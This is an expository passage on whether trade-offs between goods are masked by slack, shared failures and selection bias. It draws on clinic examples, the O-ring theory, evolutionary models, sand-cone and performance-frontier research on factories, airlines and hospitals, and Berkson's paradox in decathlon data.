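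A shared failure can also hide a trade-off. Suppose clinics have 100 usable hours in a normal week, which they divide between patients and follow-up with the same spread of shares as before, and get nothing done in a week when the records fail. The shared-budget formula applies because a failed week has no usable hours. The correlation between patients and follow-up is −1 if the records never fail, zero if they fail in one week out of 25, and +0.43 if they fail in one week out of ten.

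Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, studied production in which one weak step spoils the rest. The name refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made its O-ring seals malfunction. In his model, a product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the average share of the product's maximum value left after that worker does one task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 per cent of its value. Mistakes by different workers are assumed to be independent, so for a given amount of capital, expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

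Small differences in skill compound across tasks. With ten tasks, workers who each have a q of 0.95 keep about 60 per cent of the possible value, while workers with a q of 0.99 keep about 90 per cent. Kremer's model has one product, but it extends easily to two that depend on the same tasks. If patient visits and prescription checks both go through the same ten steps, a clinic whose staff have a q of 0.99 gets about 50 per cent more of both than a clinic whose staff have a q of 0.95.

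Kremer's theory also suggests why skilled people work together. A good anaesthetist is worth more to a hospital with good surgeons, because good surgeons spoil fewer of the operations in which the anaesthetic goes well. Such hospitals will pay more for good anaesthetists. Kremer points out that secretaries in investment banks and major law firms earn more than secretaries in retail banks and local law offices, which fits the theory, though he accepts that there may be other reasons. If hospitals hire in this way, those with the best surgery will also tend to have the best anaesthetics, nursing and records. They would look generally competent even if each employee were good at only one job.

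The theory assumes that several mediocre workers cannot replace a good one, which is more plausible for chefs than for people checking a list. If two clerks independently check each record and each misses 5 per cent of the errors, together they miss only 0.25 per cent. Kremer also considers production in stages, where workers can discard a faulty item before anyone wastes more effort on it. Double-checking and early discarding both weaken the link between the quality of one step and the final result.

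As the shared step becomes more reliable, f approaches zero and so does the covariance it causes. The two goods then become unrelated in the example with separate budgets, and the trade-off between them becomes fully visible in the example with 100 shared hours.

### Errors in a choice with many dimensions

Even a clinic whose equipment and staff never fail can choose its procedures badly. Suppose it has to choose 50 settings, such as its opening hours, the wording of its letters and the length of an appointment. These settings affect both diagnostic accuracy and patients' convenience. The same settings are ideal for both goods, except that appointments should be long for accuracy and short for convenience. This illustrative model shows how a conflict over one setting can be hard to notice when many of the others are set badly.

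Let d be the number of settings and D the distance between the two ideal points. Each good falls by the squared distance between the clinic's settings and that good's ideal. The manager aims for the midpoint but makes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s in every setting. Let t be the error in the length of an appointment, and let R² be the sum of all the squared errors, including t². The losses to the two goods are then

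R² − Dt + D²/4 for accuracy and R² + Dt + D²/4 for convenience.

R² raises both losses, while Dt lowers one and raises the other by the same amount. The variance of R² is 2ds⁴, the variance of Dt is D²s², and the two are uncorrelated. The covariance of the losses is therefore 2ds⁴ − D²s², and each loss has variance 2ds⁴ + D²s². Dividing one by the other and simplifying gives the correlation, which is the same for the goods as for the losses:

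correlation = (ds²/2 − D²/4) / (ds²/2 + D²/4).

The table uses 50 settings and ideal points 2 units apart.

| Size of errors (s) | Standard deviation of the loss to both goods (R²) | Standard deviation of the shift between goods (Dt) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.60 |

In this model, a clinic is on the frontier when its appointment length lies between the ideals for the two goods and its other 49 settings are right. A mistake in any of those 49 creates slack and harms both goods, while a small change in appointment length mainly shifts the balance between them. Halving the errors halves this shift but cuts the variation in the joint loss to a quarter. Clinics with large errors therefore differ mostly in how much they have got wrong, but as errors shrink, they come to differ mostly in which good they favour. The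 correlation between the goods approaches −1 as the errors approach zero, so shared error cannot keep it positive.

The same mathematics appears in evolutionary biology. In 1930 Ronald Fisher described an organism as a point in a space of traits, with fitness falling as the point gets further from an optimum. A mutation moves the point a random distance in a random direction. In *The fitness effect of mutations across environments*, Martin and Lenormand (2015) gave each environment its own optimum and asked whether mutations that help in one environment also help in another. If we replace environments with goods and mutations with errors, their formula for a population midway between two optima becomes the one above. The correlation between a mutation's effects in the two environments turns negative once the gain from reaching either optimum is more than half the average harm done by a mutation.

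Their model also covers populations that start far from both optima. From far enough away, the two optima lie in nearly the same direction, so a step towards one is usually a step towards the other. The clinic could be in this position if its whole set of procedures is out of date. Suppose the manager's target is 3 units from the midpoint because of settings that both goods need to change. With errors of only 0.1, the correlation between the goods is then about +0.80 instead of −0.60. Small errors therefore reveal the conflict between the goods only if the target is close to the frontier.

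Connallon, Czuppon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the prevalence of genetic trade-offs among adaptive substitutions*, used the same kind of model to study which mutations spread through a population. The population eventually reaches the midpoint between the optima, and trade-offs become more common on the way. At any given stage, large improvements are the least likely to involve a trade-off. In one example, where the two optima lie 60 degrees apart as seen from the population, their formula gives a mutation that raises average fitness by 1 per cent about a 69 per cent chance of being harmful in one of the two environments. For a mutation that raises it by 5 per cent, the chance is below 5 per cent. Chance also eliminates many mutations with small benefits before they can spread. The mutations that spread therefore involve fewer trade-offs than all the beneficial mutations that arise,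 so a record of only the successful ones underestimates how common trade-offs are.

The correlation is more misleading when a manager aims for one ideal instead of the midpoint. Suppose the health authority rewards only convenience, so the manager aims for the ideal settings for convenience and again makes errors of 0.1. The target is now 4 units below the best attainable accuracy, compared with 1 unit at the midpoint. Yet across clinics that do this, convenience and accuracy correlate at +0.24. Near the most convenient appointment length, small changes in length barely affect convenience, so most of the variation in convenience comes from mistakes in the other settings, which harm accuracy too. Martin and Lenormand give the general result that in a population well adapted to one environment, the correlation is always positive and gets weaker as the other optimum gets further away. As the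 errors shrink, it falls to zero but never becomes negative.

All these calculations assume that every setting matters to both goods. If each good depended on 50 settings but the two shared only ten, errors of 0.5 with a target at the midpoint would give a correlation of about +0.03 instead of +0.72. Martin and Lenormand list a similar assumption, that every mutation affects the same set of traits, among the more serious limits of their model. *Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy* (2020) infers that adaptive mutations affect only a few traits that matter in the environment where they evolved, but also affect other traits that matter elsewhere. If clinics' procedures work like this, a change that looks harmless where managers tested it could have side effects under new conditions.

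### When one good helps to produce another

A positive correlation can also come from *technical complementarity*, where producing one good requires producing another or makes that easier. In the earlier example, by contrast, patient visits and follow-up made each other more valuable but no easier to produce.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, explain the correlations between mental abilities in this way. In their mutualism model, each ability grows towards a limit of its own, and growth in one ability also helps the others. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. For two abilities that help each other with strength c, growth stops when

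x₁ = K₁ + cx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + cx₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels that the abilities would reach alone. Solving the equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + cK₂)/(1 − c²), and the same expression with K₁ and K₂ swapped for x₂. Each ability therefore depends on both limits. If the limits are independent and equally variable, the correlation between the abilities is 2c/(1 + c²), or about 0.38 when c is 0.2. The model needs no general skill or mistakes to produce this correlation, so it can persist when errors vanish.

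Van der Maas and colleagues report that if all abilities help each other equally, mutualism implies exactly the same variances and covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. In that case, correlations measured at a single time could not distinguish the two. Following people over time might, because mutualism predicts that people who are ahead in one ability will gain more in another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tested this on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Ren and colleagues also reported that learning to connect pieces of information and solving unfamiliar problems reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren, but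 *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* used simulated reanalyses to challenge that conclusion.

Complementary goods can still trade off against each other when they share a budget. Suppose a clinic has 100 hours and must spend at least one hour cleaning equipment for every nine hours with patients. Increasing cleaning from two hours to ten raises the most time it can spend with patients from 18 hours to 90, so even a manager who cares only about time with patients will schedule ten hours of cleaning. Beyond that, each extra hour of cleaning takes an hour away from patients. If 20 hours of cleaning would prevent more infections, a manager paid only for time with patients has no reason to provide the other ten.

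## Do trade-offs appear as factories and airlines approach their limits?

If slack hides trade-offs, they should show up among producers with little slack left. Researchers in operations management, the study of how organizations run their production and services, have argued for more than fifty years about whether this happens. The answer matters to factory managers because they have to choose what a plant will be good at if the goods really compete, but can expect it to get better at everything if it is merely badly run.

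### Choosing among goods or building them up in order

In 1969 the business scholar Wickham Skinner criticised companies for judging their factories by cost alone. Mapes (2002), in *Performance Trade-Offs in Manufacturing Plants*, explains that Skinner wanted each factory to concentrate on the few things that mattered most to its company's strategy, because no plant could do well on every measure. Later writers mostly settled on four goods: low cost, quality, dependable delivery and flexibility (how quickly a plant can change what it makes).

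After Japanese manufacturers began selling better products at lower prices, Richard Schonberger concluded in the 1980s that modern factories no longer faced trade-offs, so they should all pursue the same strategy of becoming "world class". Colin New replied that better methods had removed some trade-offs and left others. Making every car door fit as designed can save money, because the factory scraps and repairs fewer doors. But using better leather for the seats or offering a wider range of cars still costs more.

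Ferdows and De Meyer (1990), in *Lasting Improvements in Manufacturing Performance*, accepted that trade-offs were sometimes real but thought plants could avoid many of them by improving in the right order. In their view, a plant should work on quality first, then add dependability, then speed, and only then work on cutting costs directly, while putting more and more effort into everything it started earlier. They pictured this as a cone of sand, in which the sand stands for managers' effort and resources, and the cone can grow taller only if the layers underneath get wider.

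The order matters because the benefits mostly go one way. Fewer faulty parts mean lower costs, but cutting costs doesn't improve the parts. This is the technical complementarity described earlier. The exact order is less certain. Jinichiro Nakane had proposed a similar sequence for Japanese companies, but he put cost before flexibility.

Ferdows and De Meyer also tested the trade-off theory, using estimates from managers at 167 large European manufacturers of how much performance had changed between 1985 and 1987. They reasoned that if trade-offs were the rule, plants that improved on only one of four main measures should be the most common. But 62 per cent improved on more than one.

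This evidence is weaker than it looks. If each measure had improved in half the plants, independently of the others, about 69 per cent of plants would have improved on at least two. The test also assumes that, because most of these companies were large and successful, they had no slack in 1985. Yet two years later they reported, on average, 9 per cent better quality and 8 per cent better on-time delivery with no change in unit costs, so many probably had room to improve.

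The correlations between the changes are more informative. Plants that improved their on-time delivery also tended to develop products faster (0.29) and deliver faster (0.51). But changes in unit cost were almost uncorrelated with changes in quality (0.04) and slightly negatively correlated with changes in on-time delivery (−0.14, not statistically significant). The lower layers of the cone improved together to some extent, but these improvements were not linked to lower costs. Two years may have been too short for a link to appear, since in the theory, cost improves last.

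### Two frontiers

Porter (1996), in *What is Strategy?*, offered a way to reconcile the two sides with the idea of a "productivity frontier", the most value a company can deliver at a given cost with the best available technology, skills and methods. A company moving towards it can often improve several things at once. For example, manufacturers that learned to switch machines quickly between products in the 1980s cut their costs and also served customers better. They had believed they had to trade defects against costs, but Porter called this trade-off an illusion created by poor operations. He thought Japanese companies had seemed able to win on both cost and quality indefinitely because they and their rivals were far from the frontier. He expected them to face harder choices as the gap closed.

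*On theory in operations management* (Schmenner and Swink, 1998) developed this idea into the *theory of performance frontiers*. *Examining Strategy Improvements in Hospitals* (Nand and ONeill, 2022) describes the theory as having two frontiers. The *asset frontier* depends on what an organization has invested in, such as buildings and machines. The *operating frontier* depends on what it can do with those assets under its current methods. Trade-offs should become more likely as an organization approaches its asset frontier.

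Suppose a clinic pays for 100 staff hours, but its booking rules leave at most 80 of them usable. If it spends 40 hours with patients and 40 on follow-up, it is on its operating frontier. Its manager can find another hour for patients only by taking one from follow-up, and could easily think this trade-off is unavoidable. Booking rules that left 96 hours usable would allow 48 hours for each. To go beyond 100 hours, the clinic would have to hire more staff. That limit is its asset frontier, which is what "frontier" has meant so far. The gap between the two frontiers is a kind of slack that the manager may not recognize.

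Some trade-offs are built into a company's assets and organization. *Balancing Operational Efficiency and Service Quality* (Parast, Golgeci and Golmohammadi, 2025) gives the example of Continental Lite, a low-cost service that Continental Airlines set up to compete with Southwest. Southwest had built its whole operation around short, cheap flights, while Continental's organization was designed for full service. The new service suffered delays and cancellations, and complaints rose.

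The two frontiers also make the theory hard to test, because supporters can explain results that seem to contradict it. If a badly run plant shows a trade-off, they can reply that it was on its operating frontier. If a well-run plant improves at everything, they can reply that its frontier may have moved, since new technology keeps pushing frontiers outwards. The theory makes a firm prediction only when researchers measure a plant's distance to the frontier independently of whether trade-offs occur.

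### What studies of mixed plants find

Most studies have not measured how far factories or airlines are from their limits, and they have mostly found that good performance on one measure goes with good performance on others. Mapes, New and Szwejczewski (1997), in *Performance trade‐offs in manufacturing plants*, ranked 782 British plants against others in the same industry. Plants that ranked well on value added per employee also tended to rank well on consistent quality, reliable delivery, fast delivery and the rate at which they introduced new products. The exception was variety, as plants that made a wider range of products tended to add less value per employee and introduce new products more slowly.

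When Mapes looked for the cause in his later work on 953 plants, he found that the high performers had much less variable processes. They kept to their schedules, took a consistent time over each job, scrapped less and had suppliers who delivered on time. This fits the earlier account of shared failures, because one unreliable step can delay orders, raise costs and lower quality at once. A wide product range adds variability that even a well-run plant cannot avoid, which may be why the trade-off with product range was visible when the others were not.

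All these plants had entered the UK's Best Factory Awards, so they were probably better than average. So slack may vary enough to hide trade-offs even among fairly good plants. But ranking plants within an industry doesn't adjust for how much each company has invested, and a plant with newer machines may do better at everything without wasting any less.

Rosenzweig and Easton (2010), in *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?*, combined two decades of research on manufacturing trade-offs in a meta-analysis. On average, manufacturers did not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost. Rosenzweig and Easton did not rule out trade-offs, however, because most of the studies compared different plants at one time. Such a comparison mixes plants near the frontier with plants far from it, and differences in how well they are run can hide any trade-off among the best plants.

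In the earlier clinic example, patient hours and follow-up hours had a correlation of +0.19 among the wasteful clinics and −0.86 among the well-run ones. Pooling equal numbers from each group again gives a correlation of +0.19. The well-run clinics do more of both than the wasteful ones, and this difference hides the strong trade-off within the well-run group. A researcher with only the pooled data could not tell that half the clinics were close to their limits.

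### Estimating the frontier from a sample

To separate the near plants from the far ones, researchers often use *data envelopment analysis*, which estimates the frontier from the best performers in a sample. One version gives each firm an overall score that is a weighted sum of its results. A computer chooses the weights that make this firm look as good as possible, on condition that no firm in the sample would score above 100 per cent with the same weights. It then chooses new weights for the next firm. In symbols, if a firm has results y₁, y₂, … yₛ, the computer looks for weights u₁, u₂, … uₛ, none of them negative, that maximize

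u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ + … + uₛyₛ,

while the same sum stays at or below 1 for every firm. A firm that reaches 1, or 100 per cent, is on the estimated frontier.

Suppose four clinics spend these hours with patients and on follow-up: (80, 10), (50, 50), (10, 80) and (40, 40). The last clinic scores at most 80 per cent, with a weight of 0.01 on each hour, because any weights that raised its score would put the second clinic above 100 per cent. The first clinic scores 100 per cent because all the weight can go on patient hours, and no clinic spends more hours with patients. Yet if each clinic has 100 paid hours, the first wastes ten. The method compares clinics only with others in the sample, and the best of these may still be some way from what is possible.

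The sixth International Manufacturing Strategy Survey provided a larger test. In 2013 and 2014, directors of manufacturing in 22 countries rated their plants on five-point scales. Researchers selected 238 comparable firms from the replies, all with at most 500 employees, based in high-income countries and making metal products or machinery. They used data envelopment analysis to score each firm on quality, cost, delivery and flexibility. The average score was 84 per cent, and 22 firms, or 9.2 per cent, were on the estimated frontier.

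The researchers then compared firms that scored at least 95 per cent with the rest. Among the lower-scoring firms, every statistically significant correlation between two of the four measures was positive. The high scorers had fewer positive correlations and some negative ones, mainly between cost and quality and between quality and flexibility. They still had fewer positive correlations when the researchers moved the dividing line to 90 or 85 per cent. The pattern also appeared in a sample of 95 larger firms, but only weakly in a sample of 70 firms that made electronic, electrical and optical products.

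This pattern seems to fit the theory, but data envelopment analysis would produce some of it even if no trade-off existed. If one firm beats another on every measure, the method excludes the second from the estimated frontier. Of any two firms that remain, each is therefore better at something and worse at something else.

Suppose each clinic throws one die for its patient care and another for its follow-up, and every combination turns up equally often. There is no trade-off, since a double six is as likely as any other throw. Because some clinics throw a double six, the method gives every clinic a score equal to its higher die divided by six, so any clinic with at least one six is on the estimated frontier. The correlation between patient care and follow-up is −0.59 among those clinics and zero among the others.

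The effect is weaker with four measures, as in the survey. With four dice per clinic, the correlation between any two dice on the estimated frontier is about −0.14. The correlation would probably be more strongly negative in the survey, because no firm was best at everything and a firm could also reach the frontier with a high total. Eight of the 22 frontier firms got their perfect score from a single measure, much like a clinic with one six. The researchers acknowledged that their method leads one to expect negative correlations on the frontier. To measure how much of the pattern comes from the method, they could shuffle the ratings on each measure separately among the firms, which would remove any real trade-off, and repeat the analysis.

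The positive correlations among the lower-scoring firms do not come from this bias, but they could come from the ratings. One director filled in the whole questionnaire for each firm, and a director who tends to give high marks would raise all four ratings at once. The high-scoring group would then contain mostly generous directors, who would differ less in generosity, and this would also shrink the positive correlation in that group. Statistical checks showed that the answers did not reduce to a single general tendency, so generous marking is less likely to explain the whole pattern, though it could still explain part of the difference between the groups.

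The directors also rated how much their plants had changed over three years. Plants that had put more effort into quality management, reducing waste and developing new products had improved on more of the four measures. The link was weaker in firms with high scores, as we would expect if they had less slack to remove. But the scores measure firms at the end of the three years, while the theory is about how much room they had to improve at the start. Among the larger firms, the link did not weaken significantly as scores rose.

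### Following airlines over time

Researchers can avoid comparing good organizations with bad ones by following each organization over several years. Michael Lapré and Gary Scudder did this in a 2004 study of the ten largest US airlines from 1988 to 1998. They measured quality by complaints per 100,000 passengers and cost by spending per seat mile (one seat flown one mile). An airline's fleet is its main asset, so they took heavy use of the fleet as a sign that the airline was close to its asset frontier.

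Nand and ONeill, who later adapted the method for hospitals, set out how it works. Each airline's record for a year goes into one of three groups. Either cost and complaints both fell, or one fell and the other rose, or both rose. The second outcome counts as a trade-off. Lapré and Scudder left out the years when both got worse, because they wanted to compare trade-offs with improvements on both. The distance from the frontier is

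D = (highest use − this airline's use) / (highest use − lowest use),

where the highest and lowest are those seen so far in the group. If use has ranged from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, an airline at 75 per cent has a distance of 0.25. A logistic regression then estimates how the chance of a trade-off, p, changes with distance:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βD.

A negative β means that trade-offs are more likely close to the frontier.

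Parast and colleagues say the result supports both older theories. Better-performing airlines improved as the sand cone theory suggests while they were far from their asset frontiers, and they faced trade-offs when they got close. This is better evidence than the survey because it uses recorded costs and complaints instead of managers' opinions, and it measures distance from the frontier separately from the goods being compared.

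But leaving out the years when both measures got worse can bias the regression. Suppose cost and complaints are unrelated, and an airline with plenty of slack has a 70 per cent chance of improving each of them in any year. Both improve in 49 per cent of years and exactly one improves in 42 per cent, so 46 per cent of the years left in the analysis count as trade-offs. Improvement is harder closer to the frontier. If the chance for each measure falls to 50 per cent there, both improve in 25 per cent of years and exactly one improves in 50 per cent, so the share of trade-offs rises to 67 per cent. The regression would find a negative β even though improving one measure never makes the other worse.

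The result may still be right, but β does not distinguish between improvement becoming harder near the frontier and improvement in one good beginning to harm the other. Including the years when both goods got worse would help to separate the two. In the example, those years rise from 9 to 25 per cent as the airline gets closer to the frontier, whereas a real trade-off should make them rarer if each good's chance of improving stays the same.

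Fleet use is also an imperfect measure of how close an airline is to its limits. An airline can keep its planes busy while wasting money on its offices, or fly half-empty planes because of a recession its managers couldn't control. Heavy use also affects passengers directly, because an airline with every plane in the air has no spare to send if one breaks down. That is a real trade-off between cost and quality, but it may be weak evidence about airlines close to other limits, such as the number of trained crew.

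### Prompt treatment as a sign of closeness

A study of hospitals shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Nand and ONeill studied 17 large public hospitals in Australia between 2011 and 2016. They measured cost by the cost of a standard unit of care, quality by the rate of one kind of bloodstream infection, and closeness to the frontier by the share of emergency patients treated on time.

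Six hospitals improved on both cost and infections over the period, seven had fewer infections but higher costs, and four got worse on both. The hospitals that improved on both were on average the closest to the frontier, although according to the theory they should have been the furthest from it. Those with mixed results came next, and those that got worse on both were the furthest away. Nand and ONeill call this surprising but still conclude that their findings broadly support the theory. They suggest that the leading hospitals had built up their quality first and could now reduce costs, as in the sand cone model.

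A simpler explanation is that the measure of closeness to the frontier reflects competence. Patients want prompt emergency treatment, so a well-run hospital is likely to do well on that as well as on infections and cost. Prompt treatment may even indicate spare capacity, since a hospital with every bed full will struggle to see new patients on time. If so, the hospitals classed as closest to the frontier might have been among those with the most room. Nand and ONeill acknowledge that their way of locating the frontier is open to question. The study covered only 17 hospitals, so it provides little evidence for or against the theory.

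### Newer evidence from airlines

*Examining trade-offs in the airline industry* (Nand, Singh and Bhattacharya, 2023) covered all the airlines flying domestic routes in Australia over ten years. The efficient airlines traded off capabilities and also did well in the market. The study used data envelopment analysis to identify the efficient airlines, so its method may have contributed to the trade-offs it found. Their market success doesn't rule this out, because an efficient airline might do well whether or not it faced trade-offs.

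Research on other services is divided. Parast and colleagues cite a study of Belgian railway control centres in which high efficiency and uneven workloads made human error more likely. They also cite a study of service businesses in which the most efficient provided the best service. Their own data cover US airlines from 2003 to 2019, with 121 yearly records for low-cost carriers and 72 for full-service ones. They measured service by the percentage of flights that arrived within 15 minutes of schedule.

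The researchers mainly asked whether efficiency and punctuality together reduce profit. The estimated effect was negative, as they expected, but not statistically significant in their main analysis. A clear negative effect would have meant that punctuality adds less to profit at an efficient airline. That could be true even if efficiency did not make flights late, so it would not have shown a trade-off in production.

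The simple correlations in the same data are more directly relevant to the theory. Low-cost carriers flew about 2,520 passengers a year per employee, twice as many as full-service carriers did. Among low-cost carriers, records with more passengers per employee had worse punctuality (correlation −0.23), while among full-service carriers they had better punctuality (+0.39). The theory predicts this difference if low-cost carriers are closer to the limit of what their staff can do. But passengers per employee also depends on the kind of flying an airline does, and was lower for airlines with longer flights.

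Judged by the share of seats filled, however, the two groups were about equally close to the frontier, with low-cost carriers averaging 81 per cent and full-service carriers 83 per cent. Fuller planes correlated with better punctuality among low-cost carriers (+0.25). The correlation was similar among full-service carriers (+0.21) but not statistically significant. The low-cost results therefore support the theory if we measure closeness to the limit by how hard airlines work their staff, but contradict it if we use how full their planes are.

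## Are trade-offs among the best performers real or produced by selection?

Sport provides cleaner records than factories or airlines. Athletes compete under the same rules, officials time and measure them precisely, and the best train so hard that they should have little slack left. If sprinting and endurance need different muscles, the trade-off between them should appear among champions. But champions are in the data because they did well overall, and selecting people by overall performance changes the correlations between their results in separate events.

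### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a sports federation tests young athletes in two events and keeps those with the highest combined score. An athlete who is weak in one event gets in only if they are strong in the other. So among the athletes it keeps, a worse result in one event tends to go with a better result in the other, even if the two results are unrelated among all the athletes tested. Statisticians call this *Berkson's paradox*, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in the 1940s.

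Let X and Y be an athlete's abilities in the two events. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. Let T be the total, X + Y, and D the difference, X − Y. Then

Var(T) = 2 + 2ρ and Var(D) = 2 − 2ρ.

T and D are uncorrelated, and because the abilities are normal they are also independent. Choosing athletes by T therefore makes T less variable and leaves D as it was. The correlation between X and Y depends only on these two variances:

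correlation = (Var(T) − Var(D)) / (Var(T) + Var(D)).

Keeping the top 5 per cent by T shrinks Var(T) to 13.8 per cent of its original value. If the abilities are independent, Var(T) falls from 2 to 0.28 while Var(D) stays at 2, so the correlation goes from zero to −0.76. If ρ is +0.5, Var(T) falls from 3 to 0.41 while Var(D) stays at 1, and the correlation becomes −0.41. A correlation of +0.8 shrinks to +0.11, and any original correlation below about +0.76 becomes negative. An athlete in this example can still be superb at both events. Selection produces the negative correlation, through the same kind of bias that affected the firms on estimated frontiers.

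The effect is much weaker in a contest with many events. If every pair of n events has correlation ρ, keeping the top 5 per cent by total score reduces every variance and covariance by the same amount, c = 0.862(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The correlation between any two events becomes (ρ − c)/(1 − c).

| Correlation in the whole population | Top 5% by total of two events | Top 5% by total of ten events |
|---|---|---|
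| 0 | −0.76 | −0.09 |
| +0.5 | −0.41 | +0.05 |
| +0.8 | +0.11 | +0.32 |

A decathlete who is poor at the discus can make up the points in any of nine other events, so we can infer little from the weakness about their javelin throwing.

### Early stars and later champions

The effect also depends on which score decides who gets in, which matters in a current dispute about how people become outstanding. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on 34,839 leading adults in fields such as sport, science, chess and music. The world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults were nearly 90 per cent different people. Early performance predicts later performance among young and less exceptional performers, but it was negatively correlated with peak performance across the highest adult levels.

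In a reply quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne (*Selektions bias*, 2025), the researcher Michel Nivard argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the negative relationship among the elite is "the mechanical consequence of selection".

In the simple normal model, though, selecting people by adult performance alone would not make the correlation negative. If we keep the top 5 per cent by Y instead of by X + Y, a correlation of +0.5 falls only to +0.21. In this model, it can turn negative only if early performance also affects who gets into the sample among people with the same adult performance. This could happen if former child stars keep their places in national squads after their results slip. Nivard's explanation therefore requires either that early performance affects selection in some such way or that abilities don't follow the normal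 model.

Even so, the negative correlation is poor evidence that early success does harm, and Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* warns parents and coaches against reading it that way. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* (2026) uses simulations and records from chess and athletics to show that selection can create misleading trade-offs. It also shows that the results depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

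Selection can also make a real relationship look too small to matter. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes some researchers who found no strong link between cognitive ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no part in expertise. But experts may differ too little in ability for the link to show.

### Trade-offs in the decathlon

Decathletes compete in ten running, jumping and throwing events and add up their points. In 2002 a team at the University of Antwerp published an analysis of 600 world-class decathletes, which found that performances in every pair of events were positively correlated. The team had expected trade-offs because sprinters benefit from muscle fibres that contract fast and tire quickly, while distance runners benefit from slower fibres that resist fatigue.

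The Antwerp team suspected that differences in general ability were hiding the trade-offs, so they controlled for those differences in two ways. First, they looked only at the 133 athletes who had scored more than 8,000 points, among whom speed over 100 metres and speed over 1,500 metres had a correlation of −0.21. Then they calculated partial correlations for all 600 athletes, which in effect compare athletes with the same results in the other eight events. Only two of the 45 pairs of events were significantly negative, the 100 metres with the 1,500 metres and the shot put with the 1,500 metres. Thirteen pairs were still significantly positive. Van Damme and Wilson also drew on the heptathlon and all-round skating in *Human athletes and the evolution of vertebrate locomotor performance*, and concluded that trade-offs exist but that differences in general quality can mask them.

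The 8,000-point cut-off and chance could together explain the whole −0.21 correlation between the 100 and 1,500 metres. *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance* (Nguyen, Smoliga and colleagues, 2026) gives correlations for a broader group, with 8,668 decathlons by 1,007 athletes. All 45 pairs of events are positively correlated once faster times count as better, and the correlation between the 100 and 1,500 metres is +0.10. The Antwerp cut-off took the top 22 per cent by total score. If abilities were normally distributed with these correlations and all events counted equally, that selection would turn +0.10 into about −0.10. Chance could account for the remaining difference, because with only 133 athletes the 95 per cent interval around −0.21 runs from about −0.37 to −0.04.

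Even if the conflict is real, it may come from limited training time rather than from muscles. Harmon Brown, an American coach, told HealthDay (*The Ten-Sport Trade-Off*, 2002) that most decathletes despise the 1,500 metres and hardly train for it, because the training takes a lot of time and it is only one event in ten. If so, an athlete with more hours to train could improve at both distances.

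The Antwerp team also put the events on a common scale and compared each athlete's best event with his average over all ten. The correlation was −0.37, which they took to mean that excellence in one event comes at the expense of the others. In *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon*, Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues (2005) reported what they called the opposite result. They studied the 92 men who competed across five successive Olympic decathlons and found that success at this level requires a uniform and relatively high performance in every event.

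These findings conflict less than they seem to. Robbie Wilson of the Antwerp team told HealthDay that the best decathletes were very good at everything rather than excellent at one thing. A specialist may score poorly overall because excelling at one event uses up something needed for the others, or just because nine ordinary results do not add up to a high total. Neither comparison can show what would happen to a decathlete's other nine results if he became outstanding at one event.

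Athletes can also succeed with uneven skills. Nguyen and colleagues estimated each athlete's underlying skill in every event, relative to the population their model describes. Ashton Eaton, who twice set the decathlon world record, was near the very top in the 100 metres but at the 40th percentile in the shot put. Roman Šebrle, an earlier record holder, was at the 35th percentile in the 1,500 metres.

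### Four objections

In 2015 two biologists published an analysis of the personal bests of 611 US college decathletes. All 45 raw correlations were again positive, ranging from 0.2 to 0.84. The biologists objected to four methods that researchers had used to find hidden trade-offs in the Antwerp data and in a later study of footballers.

They object that discarding all but the top performers is guaranteed to produce a negative correlation, even where no trade-off exists. This overstates the problem, since a strong positive correlation can remain positive, but in the normal model selecting by total score always lowers the correlation.

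The study of footballers gave each player a quality score and removed its effect from the player's results before correlating them. The score was the first *principal component*, the weighted sum of results that captures the most variation between players. Because the score is calculated from the same results, removing its effect creates negative correlations. Suppose n events are unrelated and equally variable, and each athlete's average is subtracted from their results. Each athlete's remainders must add up to zero, so the correlation between any two events becomes −1/(n − 1). Even with no trade-off, that gives −0.25 for five events and −0.11 for ten.

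Researchers had also looked for components with positive weights for some events and negative weights for others, and interpreted these as trade-offs. But the weights of every later component must be orthogonal to those of the first, so multiplying the two sets event by event and adding the products gives zero. If the first component gives every event a positive weight, all the others must therefore mix positive and negative weights, whatever the athletes are like.

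The partial correlations in the Antwerp study have a different fault. Holding the other eight events fixed removes general quality, but it also removes anything else the two events share with any of the eight. In the biologists' simulations, partial correlations were too high by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a single estimate could easily be too high or too low.

Their own method resembles the one-factor model described earlier. They estimated how strongly each event depends on quality (its loading), corrected the loadings for bias, and subtracted the product of two events' loadings from the correlation between them. Most of the remaining correlations were within 0.1 of zero. The largest conflicts were between the 400 metres and the throws, at −0.12 to −0.14, while the remaining correlation between the 100 and 1,500 metres was −0.07. At −0.07, a physical change that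 took 42.7 seconds off an average college decathlete's 1,500 metres would add only 0.064 seconds to his 100 metres. The method's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.05 in simulations, so the true correlation between these two events could well be zero.

### Training and build

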